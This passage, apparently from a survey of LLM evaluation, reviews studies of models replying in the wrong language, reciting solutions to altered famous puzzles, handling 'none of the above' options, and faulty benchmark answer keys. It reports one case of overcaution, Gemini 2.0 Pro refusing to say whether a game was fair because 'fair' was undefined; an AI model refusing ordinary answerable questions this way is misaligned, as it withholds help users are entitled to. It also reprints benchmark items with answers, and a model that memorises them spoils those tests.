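Ordinary conversations provide some evidence about these habits in newer models. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, took 182 English conversations, had them translated into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and changed the language of the user's last message. They ran all the models without extended reasoning and counted how often the reply was in the language of that message:

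| Model | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

GPT-5 followed the user in both directions. Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ almost never returned to English once a conversation had begun in another language, but they also rarely stayed in English when an English conversation changed to Spanish. When one of the two languages is English, this looks more like a preference for the other language than what Kim and colleagues call context-anchoring, in which the model keeps to the conversation's established language. Context-anchoring fits only the results in the second column.

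Claude Opus 4.5 followed no simple rule when the user switched between two foreign languages. It switched with the user in 81.3% of conversations that went from Spanish to Arabic, but in only 19.2% of those that went from Arabic to Spanish. GPT-5 switched in at least 96% of cases for each of the four pairs that the researchers tried.

The length of the conversation affected how often some models returned to English. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 82.4% of the short conversations and 60.9% of the long ones, while GPT-5's rate hardly changed.

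Kim and colleagues then added "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message" to the system prompt, the text in which a developer sets general rules for a model. The instruction made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.5 replied in English 7.1% of the time with it and 7.7% without it. The researchers tried only this wording, and a stronger or more prominent instruction might have worked better.

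This result supports the idea that habit alone can cause failures on the language test. A model only has to notice which language the last message is in, with no hidden puzzle to solve. Models can evidently also follow the content of a conversation and still reply in the wrong language. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 49.9% of the tasks after a return to English, compared with 48.5% when the whole conversation was in the other language.

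But the two tests involve different habits. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided English when a conversation had begun in another language. Hagendorff and Fabi's items are single English prompts that mention another language by name. Given such a prompt, a model that follows the user's language and one that keeps to the earlier language would both tend toward English. The results for conversations therefore don't predict how GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 would score on the language test.

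### Reasoning models and models of 2026

No one appears to have published results on the language test for reasoning models or for models released in 2026. The existing scores cover 18 models available by April 2025, all answering without written reasoning. Many newer models can run with their reasoning turned off, as in the study of conversations, so the original test could be repeated on them.

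With reasoning turned on, the test would measure something else, because the model could work out in writing which language the rule requires and would then only have to reply in it. Scores would probably rise a lot on easy items. Any remaining errors would be more informative, because a tester could check whether the model had written "Polish" before replying in English.

Written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a rule, though. The closest evidence on recent models comes from *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, a 2026 translation study that gave models a rule assigning a word an unusual meaning. In one of five versions of the prompt, the model was supposed to ignore the rule. GPT-5.5 wrongly used the unusual meaning in 29.1% of these cases without reasoning, and in none of them with a medium amount of reasoning.

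Two Qwen3 models changed in the opposite direction. With reasoning turned on, the share of all prompts on which Qwen3-8B used the unusual meaning rose from 56.7% to 98.6%, and Qwen3-32B's share rose from 88.4% to 99.6%. A fifth of the prompts told the models to ignore the rule, so the 8B model with reasoning on must have disobeyed at least 93% of those instructions.

Reasoning models may not reason in the language they are told to use. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models told to think in Bengali or Yoruba did so less than 20% of the time. A different prompting method forced them to use the right language, but it often lowered their accuracy, and the loss was large in Yoruba.

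## Well-known puzzles with one condition changed

An altered puzzle is a well-known puzzle with a small edit that changes its answer, often to a trivial one. Models have probably read the original many times, usually with its solution. The edit should make the puzzle easier for a model that follows the text of the prompt, but many models give the original solution anyway. As with the conditional language rule, following the prompt requires the model to go against a strong habit.

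Changing one condition in a well-known puzzle makes the usual method unnecessary or causes it to give a wrong answer. The usual method still works in the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, which changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems.

### Chameleons that can pair off

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, took 97 logic puzzles that are common on the internet and edited each one by hand to make its answer obvious. They call the edited versions unpuzzles. In one of the original puzzles, an island has chameleons of three colors. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The solver has to work out whether all of them can end up the same color.

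| Version | Starting groups | Can all end up the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Famous puzzle | 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons | No |
| Unpuzzle | 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons | Yes |
| Unpuzzle in a new setting | 31 Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch teams when they meet | Yes |

The famous version needs a short proof. Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colors and adds two to the third. Losing one and gaining two have the same effect on a count's remainder after division by 3, so all three remainders change in the same way. They start at 1, 0 and 2, so they always stay different. If every chameleon had the same color, the other two counts would both be zero and have equal remainders, so the chameleons can never all become one color.

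The unpuzzle needs no proof. The 15 purple chameleons meet the 15 yellow ones, and all 30 turn maroon.

Gemini 1.5 Pro used remainders on the unpuzzle and wrongly answered no. OpenAI's o1 also used remainders but answered yes. It showed that the remainders don't rule out an all-maroon ending and concluded that this ending was possible, without describing any way to reach it. Malek and colleagues marked o1's response correct because they graded only the final answer.

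Some of the other replies contradict the question more openly:

- **A boat.** Four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg. The boat carries 100 kg in the original and 300 kg in the unpuzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, noted that the total was within the limit, and still planned five crossings.
- **Ducks.** There are two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left. The answer is five, but o1 gave the original puzzle's answer of three and explained that "Chicken" was one duck's nickname.
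- **Socks.** All the socks in a drawer are green. Gemini 1.5 Pro claimed that a person must take out 11 to be sure of a matching pair.

### Results on the unpuzzles

All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. These are seven of them:

| Model | Famous puzzles | Unpuzzles | Percentage-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
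| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |

The paper's text reports a drop of 9.1 to 54 points, which doesn't match these scores. Newer models and reasoning models generally did better on the unpuzzles.

For eight of the models, the researchers also checked whether each solution contained material from the famous puzzle that didn't belong there. They found such material in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers and 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36. About a fifth of all replies from these two models were wrong answers with a solution almost identical to the famous puzzle's.

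The scores exaggerate how often a small edit fools a model, because the instructions for writing unpuzzles included checking that large models still gave the old solution or answer, and trying another edit if they didn't. Newer models may score higher partly because the unpuzzles weren't selected to fool them.

### The same logic in a new setting

The version with football fans comes from a control experiment. A model could fail an unpuzzle because it recalls the famous solution or because it can't solve even the trivial problem. To tell these causes apart, Malek and colleagues took 64 unpuzzles with simple answers and had two models rewrite them with a new setting and vocabulary but the same logic. The researchers then checked the rewrites and edited some.

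| Model | Famous puzzles | Unpuzzles | Unpuzzles in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this experiment scored 5 to 19 points higher in the new setting. This is better evidence of recall than the none-of-the-others replacement, because both versions here should be equally easy and differ mainly in how closely their wording resembles the famous puzzle.

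How the researchers chose the items weakens this evidence, though. They kept unpuzzles that models got wrong, and kept a rewrite only if the model that wrote it could solve it. Both rules would widen the gap even if recall played no part. For o3, the gap is also only about three questions out of 64.

In the new setting, o1 still got 41% of these supposedly obvious questions wrong, and these errors are harder to explain. The football fans follow the same unusual rule as the chameleons, so a model could recognize the puzzle without its original wording. Some of the questions may also be less clear than intended.

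### One word in a school problem

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, made a larger set of altered problems in Chinese, called RoR-Bench. Seventeen people collected easy problems, mostly from brain-teaser blogs and children's puzzle collections, and changed as little of the wording as possible. Each altered problem had to require a different solution method and have only one reasonable answer. At least one moderator checked each pair of original and altered problems. RoR-Bench has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images.

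In one problem, a boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water travels downstream for 8 hours on a river that flows at 3 km/h. The question is how long the return trip takes:

1. Downstream, the boat moves at 15 + 3 = 18 km/h.
2. In 8 hours it covers 18 × 8 = 144 km.
3. Upstream, it moves at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, so the return takes 144/12 = 12 hours.

In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream, so it moves only as fast as the river and covers 3 × 8 = 24 km. The return takes 24/12 = 2 hours, but o1 calculated 12 hours again. It made the same mistake when "floating" replaced "drifting", and accounted for the difference only when the problem used both words.

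The researchers tested 23 models on the text problems, running two of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model answered every problem five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The last column shows scores on the altered problems when the researchers added a statement that the problem contained no mistakes and that the model should follow its literal meaning.

| Model | Original | Altered | Relative drop | Altered, with the statement |
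|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 74% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 65% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% | 69% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 77.3% | 26.8% | 65% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 21.3% | 71% | 27.9% |

Yan and colleagues write that accuracy losses often exceed 60%. Every model's accuracy fell by more than 60% in relative terms, but only five models lost more than 60 percentage points. The average loss was 52 points.

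Reasoning hardly helped here, although reasoning models did better than most others on the unpuzzles. The change may be easier to notice in the unpuzzles. A boat that can carry everyone removes the difficulty of a river-crossing puzzle, while "drifting" is one word in a problem that otherwise looks ordinary, so a model can overlook it and reason carefully about the wrong problem.

### Typing errors and impossible problems

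A model might notice the change, take it for a typing error, and answer the question it presumes was intended. That could be helpful, since someone who sends a slightly odd version of a famous problem may well have miscopied it. The statement that the problem contained no mistakes was meant to test this explanation. It raised scores on the altered problems by about five points on average and by 11 points for o1. Correcting presumed errors may therefore explain part of the drop, but most of the drop remained even with the statement.

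But the statement lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, the model refused to answer because the problem didn't define "fair".

Examples helped somewhat more. When o1 received the statement together with the original problem and its solution, it scored 49.4% on the altered problems. This was the best result among the models the researchers highlight, but still far below o1's 86.1% on the originals.

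Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution. One, for example, asks how to find a ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. o1 recognized that such problems were unsolvable 13.8% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 3.1% of the time. When given the statement and an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 improved from 13.1% to 58.1%, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 11.3%. These failures resemble those after answer deletion, where models also tend to assume that a question has an answer.

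The unsolvable problems explain only a small part of the low scores. Without them, o1 would have scored about 34% on the altered text problems instead of 29.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 about 28% instead of 22.7%.

On the image problems, models lost an average of 35 points. Many of the pictures show famous optical illusions, and the altered question asks about something else in the picture. GPT-4.5 fell from 91.2% on the original questions to 17.9% on the altered ones, while Amazon's Nova Pro fell only from 60.4% to 51.6%. The researchers found that OpenAI's models were more likely to identify the illusion in their replies. Recognizing the illusion helps with the original question but may distract a model from the altered one.

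The grading adds some uncertainty. GPT-4o, the grader, sometimes disputed the answer key instead of the model's reply, so the researchers told it not to question the key. They regard these disputes as another sign that models recite familiar solutions. But with that instruction, the grader will also mark a good reply wrong whenever the key is mistaken.

### Phantom recall

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. They call it phantom recall when a model confidently repeats a memorized solution that no longer fits. In one puzzle, a condemned man must choose between three rooms, which contain raging fires, trained shooters and hungry lions. In the famous version, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. In the variant, they haven't eaten for three days, but one model still chose the lions' room, claiming that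 they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

The researchers tested 11 models and compared three pairs of commercial ones as "thinking" and "non-thinking" models:

| Models compared | Scores on the variants | Only the first was right | Only the second was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | 59.7%, 29.5% | 48 puzzles | 3 puzzles |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.4%, 48.3% | 33 puzzles | 18 puzzles |
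| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.4%, 46.3% | 37 puzzles | 25 puzzles |

o3's lead over GPT-4o is far too large to be chance, while the difference between the two Claude models could be. Each pair consists of two different models, so even a clear lead can't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning.

According to the paper, the best models solve the original puzzles almost perfectly. But some of the variants are so unclear that the lower scores can't be attributed to recall of the original answers alone. In one variant, three ants on a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely a head-on collision is. The answer key gives zero, because ants that all go clockwise never meet head-on. Models answered 3/4, which is correct if each ant picks its direction at random, and one reply explicitly stated this interpretation. The models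 may have been repeating the well-known answer to the original puzzle, but the phrase makes little sense, and many people would probably read it the same way.

The researchers classified the errors by splitting written solutions into steps and judging each step's premise and conclusion. They used 50 solutions from five small open models, and GPT-4o did the larger analysis. About half of the steps were sound, and 25% to 35% reached a wrong conclusion. The most common fault in a premise was insufficient evidence, followed by assumptions the puzzle didn't support. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 71% of a sample.

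None of these categories is specifically for answers that repeat a famous solution. An unsupported assumption might come from the original puzzle or from somewhere else. The paper concludes that phantom recall and overly elaborate answers dominate the errors, but its error counts don't show this.

The researchers also prompted the models not to use memorized solutions or unstated assumptions, and to reread the question before finishing. This raised the open models' accuracy by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The best of them, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 49.7% to 56.4%.

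### Alice's sisters and the car wash

Models can also fail on easy questions that aren't edited versions of a famous puzzle. An early example comes from *Alice in Wonderland*, a 2024 paper by Nezhurina and colleagues. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. Leading models of the time often failed to count her, and their accuracy changed a lot when only the numbers changed. In later tests by the same group, reasoning models did much better, but their accuracy still varied between versions of some related problems.

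A similar question spread in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. In one company's test, 11 of 53 models answered correctly on the first try, and only five did so in all ten runs. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% answered correctly.

The models probably make this mistake because the question resembles ordinary ones about short trips, where walking is the sensible choice. Unlike a well-known puzzle, it has no famous solution for them to repeat.

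The question is fair if it is meant to test whether a model checks its advice against the user's goal. It states the purpose of the trip, and a person who follows the advice to walk will arrive without the car.

The car wash question is a less convincing test of whether a model knows how a car wash works. People rarely ask about a choice that has only one workable option, so a listener may look for an interpretation that makes the question sensible. For example, the car might already be at the car wash, or the person might want to check the opening hours first. The question also doesn't invite the model to ask what the user means. More than a quarter of the people asked gave the wrong answer, though they presumably know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

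The figures for people and models also measure different things. The 71.5% is the share of people who answered correctly in a single attempt, while five out of 53 is the share of models that answered correctly ten times in a row. A model with a 71.5% chance of answering correctly in each independent run would get all ten right only about 3.5% of the time (0.715¹⁰). The models' first-run result is the fairer comparison, and at 21% correct it is still much lower than the result for people.

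One question is also weak evidence about a model's general ability, and its spread online makes contamination likely in later models.

### Easy questions for the models of late 2026

Google DeepMind released a broader test of easy questions in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 544 text and image prompts, which fall into 20 categories such as basic arithmetic, common sense and following strict instructions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

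The exam is mainly meant to measure reliability. Of the eighteen models tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on single attempts. When scored on being consistently right across a whole family of prompts, they averaged 85.8%. Faisal attributes the best score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Some smaller, faster models were far less reliable, and one scored 18.6%.

Whole-family scoring is strict, much like ReAcc in the medical study. Suppose a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random would pass only about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The top models passed a much larger share, so if this is the scoring rule, their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. They would then be failing mainly on particular kinds of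 question, rather than occasionally on any question.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. A model that misreads a picture won't necessarily correct the mistake by reasoning for longer, whereas in the altered text puzzles all the necessary information is in the prompt and the model can reread it.

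The exam's error rates are higher than they would be on randomly chosen easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure also had to be surprising enough that people would want to share it. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Some of this progress may come from the selection, since the questions were chosen in May and June because models of that time got them wrong.

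Even on these selected questions, the best models rarely make non-visual mistakes. If visual errors make up 73% of their mistakes too, a model that is wrong on 3% of its attempts makes a non-visual mistake on only about 0.8% of them. This is far below o1's 40% error rate on the unpuzzles, but the two tests measure different things. The exam's questions are newly written, so a model has no famous solution to repeat. Its closest match to an altered puzzle is a category of 52 prompts with strict instructions that go against a model's usual way of answering.

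The exam therefore suggests that the best models of late 2026 seldom get simple text questions wrong, but it doesn't show whether they still recite solutions to famous puzzles. The newest models in the three studies of altered puzzles date from spring 2025. Rerunning the old tests would only partly answer the question, because the unpuzzles and RoR-Bench are public and newer models may have been trained on them. A better test would use fresh edits, chosen without first checking which ones a model gets wrong, and would also pose the same logic in an unfamiliar setting.

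## What a fall in accuracy does and does not show

A model that does worse on an altered question may have remembered the answer to the original. But it may also tend to avoid "None of the above", rely on elimination, or follow an instruction to pick a listed option. Or the altered question may simply be harder. Several of these explanations can be true of the same model, and all of them predict a fall, so comparing the original with the altered version can't tell them apart. Other comparisons can:

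| Explanation | What it predicts | Control that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of seen answers | A larger fall on published questions than on new ones | New questions of equal difficulty with the same number of options, or the same logic in unfamiliar wording |
| Habit of avoiding "None of the above" | A fall when the option is correct but not when it is a distractor | Different wordings of the option, on items where it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong |
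| Elimination | A smaller fall when the distractors are easy to reject | Each option shown alone, or unrelated options in place of the distractors |
| Obedience to the format | Few bad choices once the prompt allows abstention | Permission to abstain, both on items with a correct option and on items without one |
| A harder task | A fall among people who know the subject too | The same altered items given to people, and a separate measure of how well the model rejects each distractor |

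When the correct answer is deleted, a model may pick a wrong option because it is following the instruction to choose one. That can't explain a fall in accuracy when the correct answer is replaced with "none of the others", because the model can then follow the instructions and still be right. The habits that may affect accuracy also differ between formats. Under the conditional language rule, the relevant habit is replying in English, so Hagendorff and Fabi's reversed control made English the correct language.

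Testing a model on unpublished questions can put a rough upper limit on how much of a fall in accuracy recall explains. Suppose a model loses 24 points on published questions and 20 on otherwise similar unpublished ones. Recall of the published questions then explains about 4 points, and something else must explain the other 20. The UNED drops were also large on a private exam, so recall can explain similarly little of them.

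### Rejecting every distractor

*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide for exam writers, warns that making "none of the above" the right answer may turn a question into a true/false item, because the test-taker has to judge each option. One can calculate how much this extra work would lower the accuracy of a model that has memorized nothing.

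Let *r* be the probability that the model rejects a given distractor. A question with *M* options has *M* − 1 distractors. If the model judges each one independently and picks "None of the other answers" only after rejecting them all, its score after the replacement is

*r*^(*M* − 1)

With four options and *r* = 0.9, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. A model that recognizes the right answer to 90% of the original questions would therefore fall to about 73%. On MMLU, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, and a rejection rate of 87% would be enough to produce that score. The drop alone therefore doesn't prove that o3-mini memorized answers, though this calculation doesn't show that o3-mini works this way.

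The score depends heavily on the number of options. At the same rejection rate, it would be 81% with three options and 39% with ten. Starting from 90%, the relative drop would be 10% on three-option questions and 19% on four-option ones. The private UNED exam appears to contain many three-option questions, which alone could explain the seven-point gap between its average relative drop and MMLU's.

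The calculation assumes that the model has no bias against the new option and that it evaluates each distractor separately. A model that first works out the answer and then finds that it is not listed, as o3-mini may have done in mathematics, does not need to evaluate the distractors this way and could stay close to 90%.

The size of the drop also depends on how the model answered the original questions. In the table, it recognizes the right option 90% of the time and rejects each distractor 90% of the time, always independently:

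| How the model answers the original | Original | Replacement | Percentage-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random among the options it accepts, or among all four if it accepts none | 79.2% | 72.9% | 6.3 |
| Picks the right option whenever it recognizes it, and otherwise gets the question wrong | 90.0% | 72.9% | 17.1 |
| Does the same, but also finds the right option by elimination if it has rejected the other three | 97.3% | 72.9% | 24.4 |

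The third model has the same knowledge of single options as the other two. It loses the most accuracy because elimination raised its original score.

### When judgments are correlated

Independence is the least realistic assumption, since a model that is weak on a topic will probably wrongly accept more than one distractor on the same question. Suppose it rejects each distractor 100% of the time on half the questions and 80% of the time on the rest. The average is still 90%, but the score after the replacement is (100% + 51.2%)/2 = 75.6%.

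If all the mistakes fell on the same tenth of the questions, the score would be 90%. If no question had more than one mistake, the three distractors would cause mistakes on 30% of the questions, and the score would be 70%. The score can therefore range from 70% to 90%, and it is near the bottom of that range if the mistakes are independent. The replacement lowers the score less when mistakes tend to fall on the same questions.

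The experiment in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* allows a rough check. It measured how often models rejected single wrong options on MMLU and how often they chose "None of the above" when it was correct. The third column applies the formula to the second:

| Model | Rejects a wrong option | Predicted choice of "None of the above" | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
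| Llama 3 70B | 41.7% | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58.8% | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.5% | 32.1% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 38.9% | 60.3% |

Three models did better than predicted, as would happen if their mistakes clustered on certain questions. Seeing all the options together may also have helped them. GPT-3.5 did worse than predicted, although it rejected wrong options more reliably than Llama or Mixtral. The task's difficulty doesn't easily explain this result, so GPT-3.5 probably also avoided the option itself.

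### How people do on the same kind of question

When "None of the above" was the correct answer, GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU fell by 31% in relative terms and o3-mini's by 27%. The students studied by DiBattista and colleagues, who took a different test, had a relative drop of 32%. A fall of this size can therefore occur without a language model's kind of memory.

Education researchers generally expect such a fall. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of idealized tests, finds that adding this option makes questions harder, as nearly all published experiments have also found. It also predicts that guessing offsets part of the loss when "none of the above" is correct. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists the option among the flaws that can keep prepared students from showing what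 they know.

The effect varies, though. In one comparison, 142 high-school students found an English reading test easier when "none of the above" was among the options. They took that version two weeks after a parallel test without that option, so practice may have helped them.

People and models also seem to differ in when they choose "none of the above". According to *A novel examination of none-of-the-above as it influences examinee item responses*, a dissertation on human test-takers, people tend to select it more often when it is wrong. The models tested by Tam and colleagues scored nearly as well as usual when it was wrong and did badly when it was right. A similar fall in accuracy may therefore have different causes in people and models. If people are willing to choose the option, the difficulty of the question explains their errors better than avoidance does.

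The phrase "none of the above" may unsettle students. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* mentions students' complaints that the option makes them second-guess themselves, even when it isn't the correct answer.

A direct comparison would give people and models the same items. Tollefson and Chen (1986) used a suitable design with graduate students, writing parallel questions on measurement, statistical terms and synonyms in three formats: without "none of the above", with it as the correct answer, and with it as a wrong answer. Giving models all three formats as well would show whether their accuracy falls more than people's does, and whether it falls because they avoid choosing "none of the above".

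### When the answer key is wrong

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) discusses an MMLU question that asks which biotic factor (one involving living things) could affect a population's growth. The options are a volcanic eruption, a melting glacier, the destruction of the ozone layer and a sudden reduction in the animals' food. The answer key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, but the correct answer is the reduction in food.

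The answer key marks the ozone layer as correct, but the right answer is the food, so a model that knows the biology chooses the food and gets no credit. A script that replaces the marked answer with "None of the other answers" removes the ozone layer and leaves the food, so the model's correct choice still gets no credit. If the marked answer were deleted instead, the tester would count the same correct choice as an invalid forced choice.

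After replacement, a wrong key lowers both of this model's scores and leaves the difference between them unchanged. After answer deletion, however, a perfect model should make no invalid choices, so each wrong key adds an error that the model did not make.

The item can lower a model's accuracy only if the model first chose the ozone layer, either because it made the mistake in the answer key or because it had memorized that answer. If the model then switches to the food, its score falls even though its answer is now correct. Restricting the analysis to items originally marked correct excludes a model that chose the food from the start, but still includes one that switched to it.

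*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, counting unclear questions as well as wrong answer keys. The estimate is based on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 questions that experts rechecked. For a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for more wrong keys by giving 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They examined the 69 questions on which all 12 models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key (EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*, 2026).

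The experts resolved 63 of the disputes, and the answer key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different answer for the other. MMLU-Redux had already covered 34 of the disputes, so 29 of the errors were new.

One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. But the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports, so GDP stays the same, as all 12 models answered.

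Yue and Vance looked only at questions where all 12 models' answers differed from the key, so their figure of 63 out of 69 isn't MMLU's error rate. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys among the questions they used. Adding the 29 new ones gives at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the 5,406 questions. Checking only the questions where all 12 models differ from the key also misses most errors, since this happened for only 34 of the 85 corrected keys.

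### Why agreement between models is not proof

Models can agree because they make the same mistake. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the items so that the two models' answers no longer lined up, the figure was 26% to 27%. Agreement among 12 models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 12 independent opinions.

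*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when all eight candidate answers agreed, they were wrong between 13.4% and 22.3% of the time on three collections of medical questions, and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, a harder medical test. Answers were scored against the published key, so some may have been marked wrong because of errors in the key. Even so, these rates make it unsafe to correct a key just because the models' answers differ from it.

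Nananukul and Kejriwal used a stricter check on their medical questions. They had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 612 keys without seeing the tested models' answers, and had a second reviewer try to defend each key that it rejected. The first pass flagged 136 questions, and 125 of the flags survived. Most of the surviving flags weren't for plainly wrong keys. Among the questions on which the leading models disagreed, 60 flags survived:

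| Fault | Questions |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous or flawed question | 39 |
| Another equally defensible answer | 15 |
| Wrong key | 4 |
| Outdated key | 2 |

A tester who checks only whether each marked answer is correct would miss the 15 questions that still list another defensible answer after the marked one is removed.

Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. But *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after a revision. When models answer nearly every question correctly, faulty questions can make up a large share of their remaining errors.

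A wrong answer key can even give a weaker model the higher score. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a question that asks how many divisors a number has, where the number is the product of the divisor counts of 11 and 20. Those counts are 2 and 6, so the number is 12, which has 6 divisors. The correct answer is therefore 6, but a program that extracted the key from the written solution took 12. Qwen3-32B answered 6 in all 20 attempts and got no credit, while the smaller Qwen3-8B answered 12 every time and got full credit.

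### Testing a drop for significance

Even with perfect keys, a drop on a small test may be chance. Suppose a model answers 20 questions in both formats, with these results:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 11 | 6 |
| Original wrong | 1 | 2 |

The model scored 17 out of 20 on the originals and 12 out of 20 on the altered versions, so its accuracy fell from 85% to 60%. The exact form of McNemar's test works as follows:

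1. Set aside the 13 questions with the same result both times. This leaves seven that switched, six to wrong and one to right.
2. Assume that the format makes no difference. Each switch is then equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss.
3. Seven tosses have 2⁷ = 128 possible outcomes. Exactly six switches to wrong can happen in seven ways and all seven in one way, so the probability of at least six is 8/128 = 6.25%.
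4. Double this to allow for an equally large change in the other direction. The result is *p* = 12.5%.

This 25-point drop is thus not significant at the usual 5% level. If the test had 40 questions and every count in the table doubled, the drop would still be 25 points, but *p* would be about 1.3%. A result that isn't significant may come from a test too small to detect a real drop.

Models also vary between attempts at the same question. Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models on Humanity's First Exam scored 100% on its question families when judged by their best results over four attempts, but 85.8% when every attempt had to succeed. This variation can look like a format effect if a tester keeps only the questions a model solved in a single earlier run. A model with a 90% chance on every question would appear to fall from 100% to 90% on those questions, even if the tester repeated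 them unchanged. The tester can measure how much of the drop comes from this variation by running the original questions a second time.

### GSM-Symbolic and its re-analysis

The best-known dispute about drops of this kind concerns GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024. They turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then generated 50 new versions of each problem. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models couldn't really reason and depended on patterns from their training data.

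*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Only eight showed a statistically significant change.

Długosz and colleagues extended the logic of the paired test from one altered version of each original, as in McNemar's test, to 50. The answers to those 50 versions aren't independent, because if a problem is hard for a model, the model will probably fail many of them. The researchers therefore used a mixed model, a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty and then estimates whether the odds of a correct answer differ between the original and new versions. They repeated the estimate on 2,000 random resamples of the templates to see how much it varied.

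Although the test has 5,000 new problems, each model's original score depends on just 100 questions. If a model answers 80 of them correctly, the standard error of that score is 4 points, so moderate drops are hard to distinguish from chance. The 12 models without significant changes may have had real drops that the test couldn't detect. But 20 tests at the 5% level would produce only one false alarm on average, so some of the eight significant changes are probably real.

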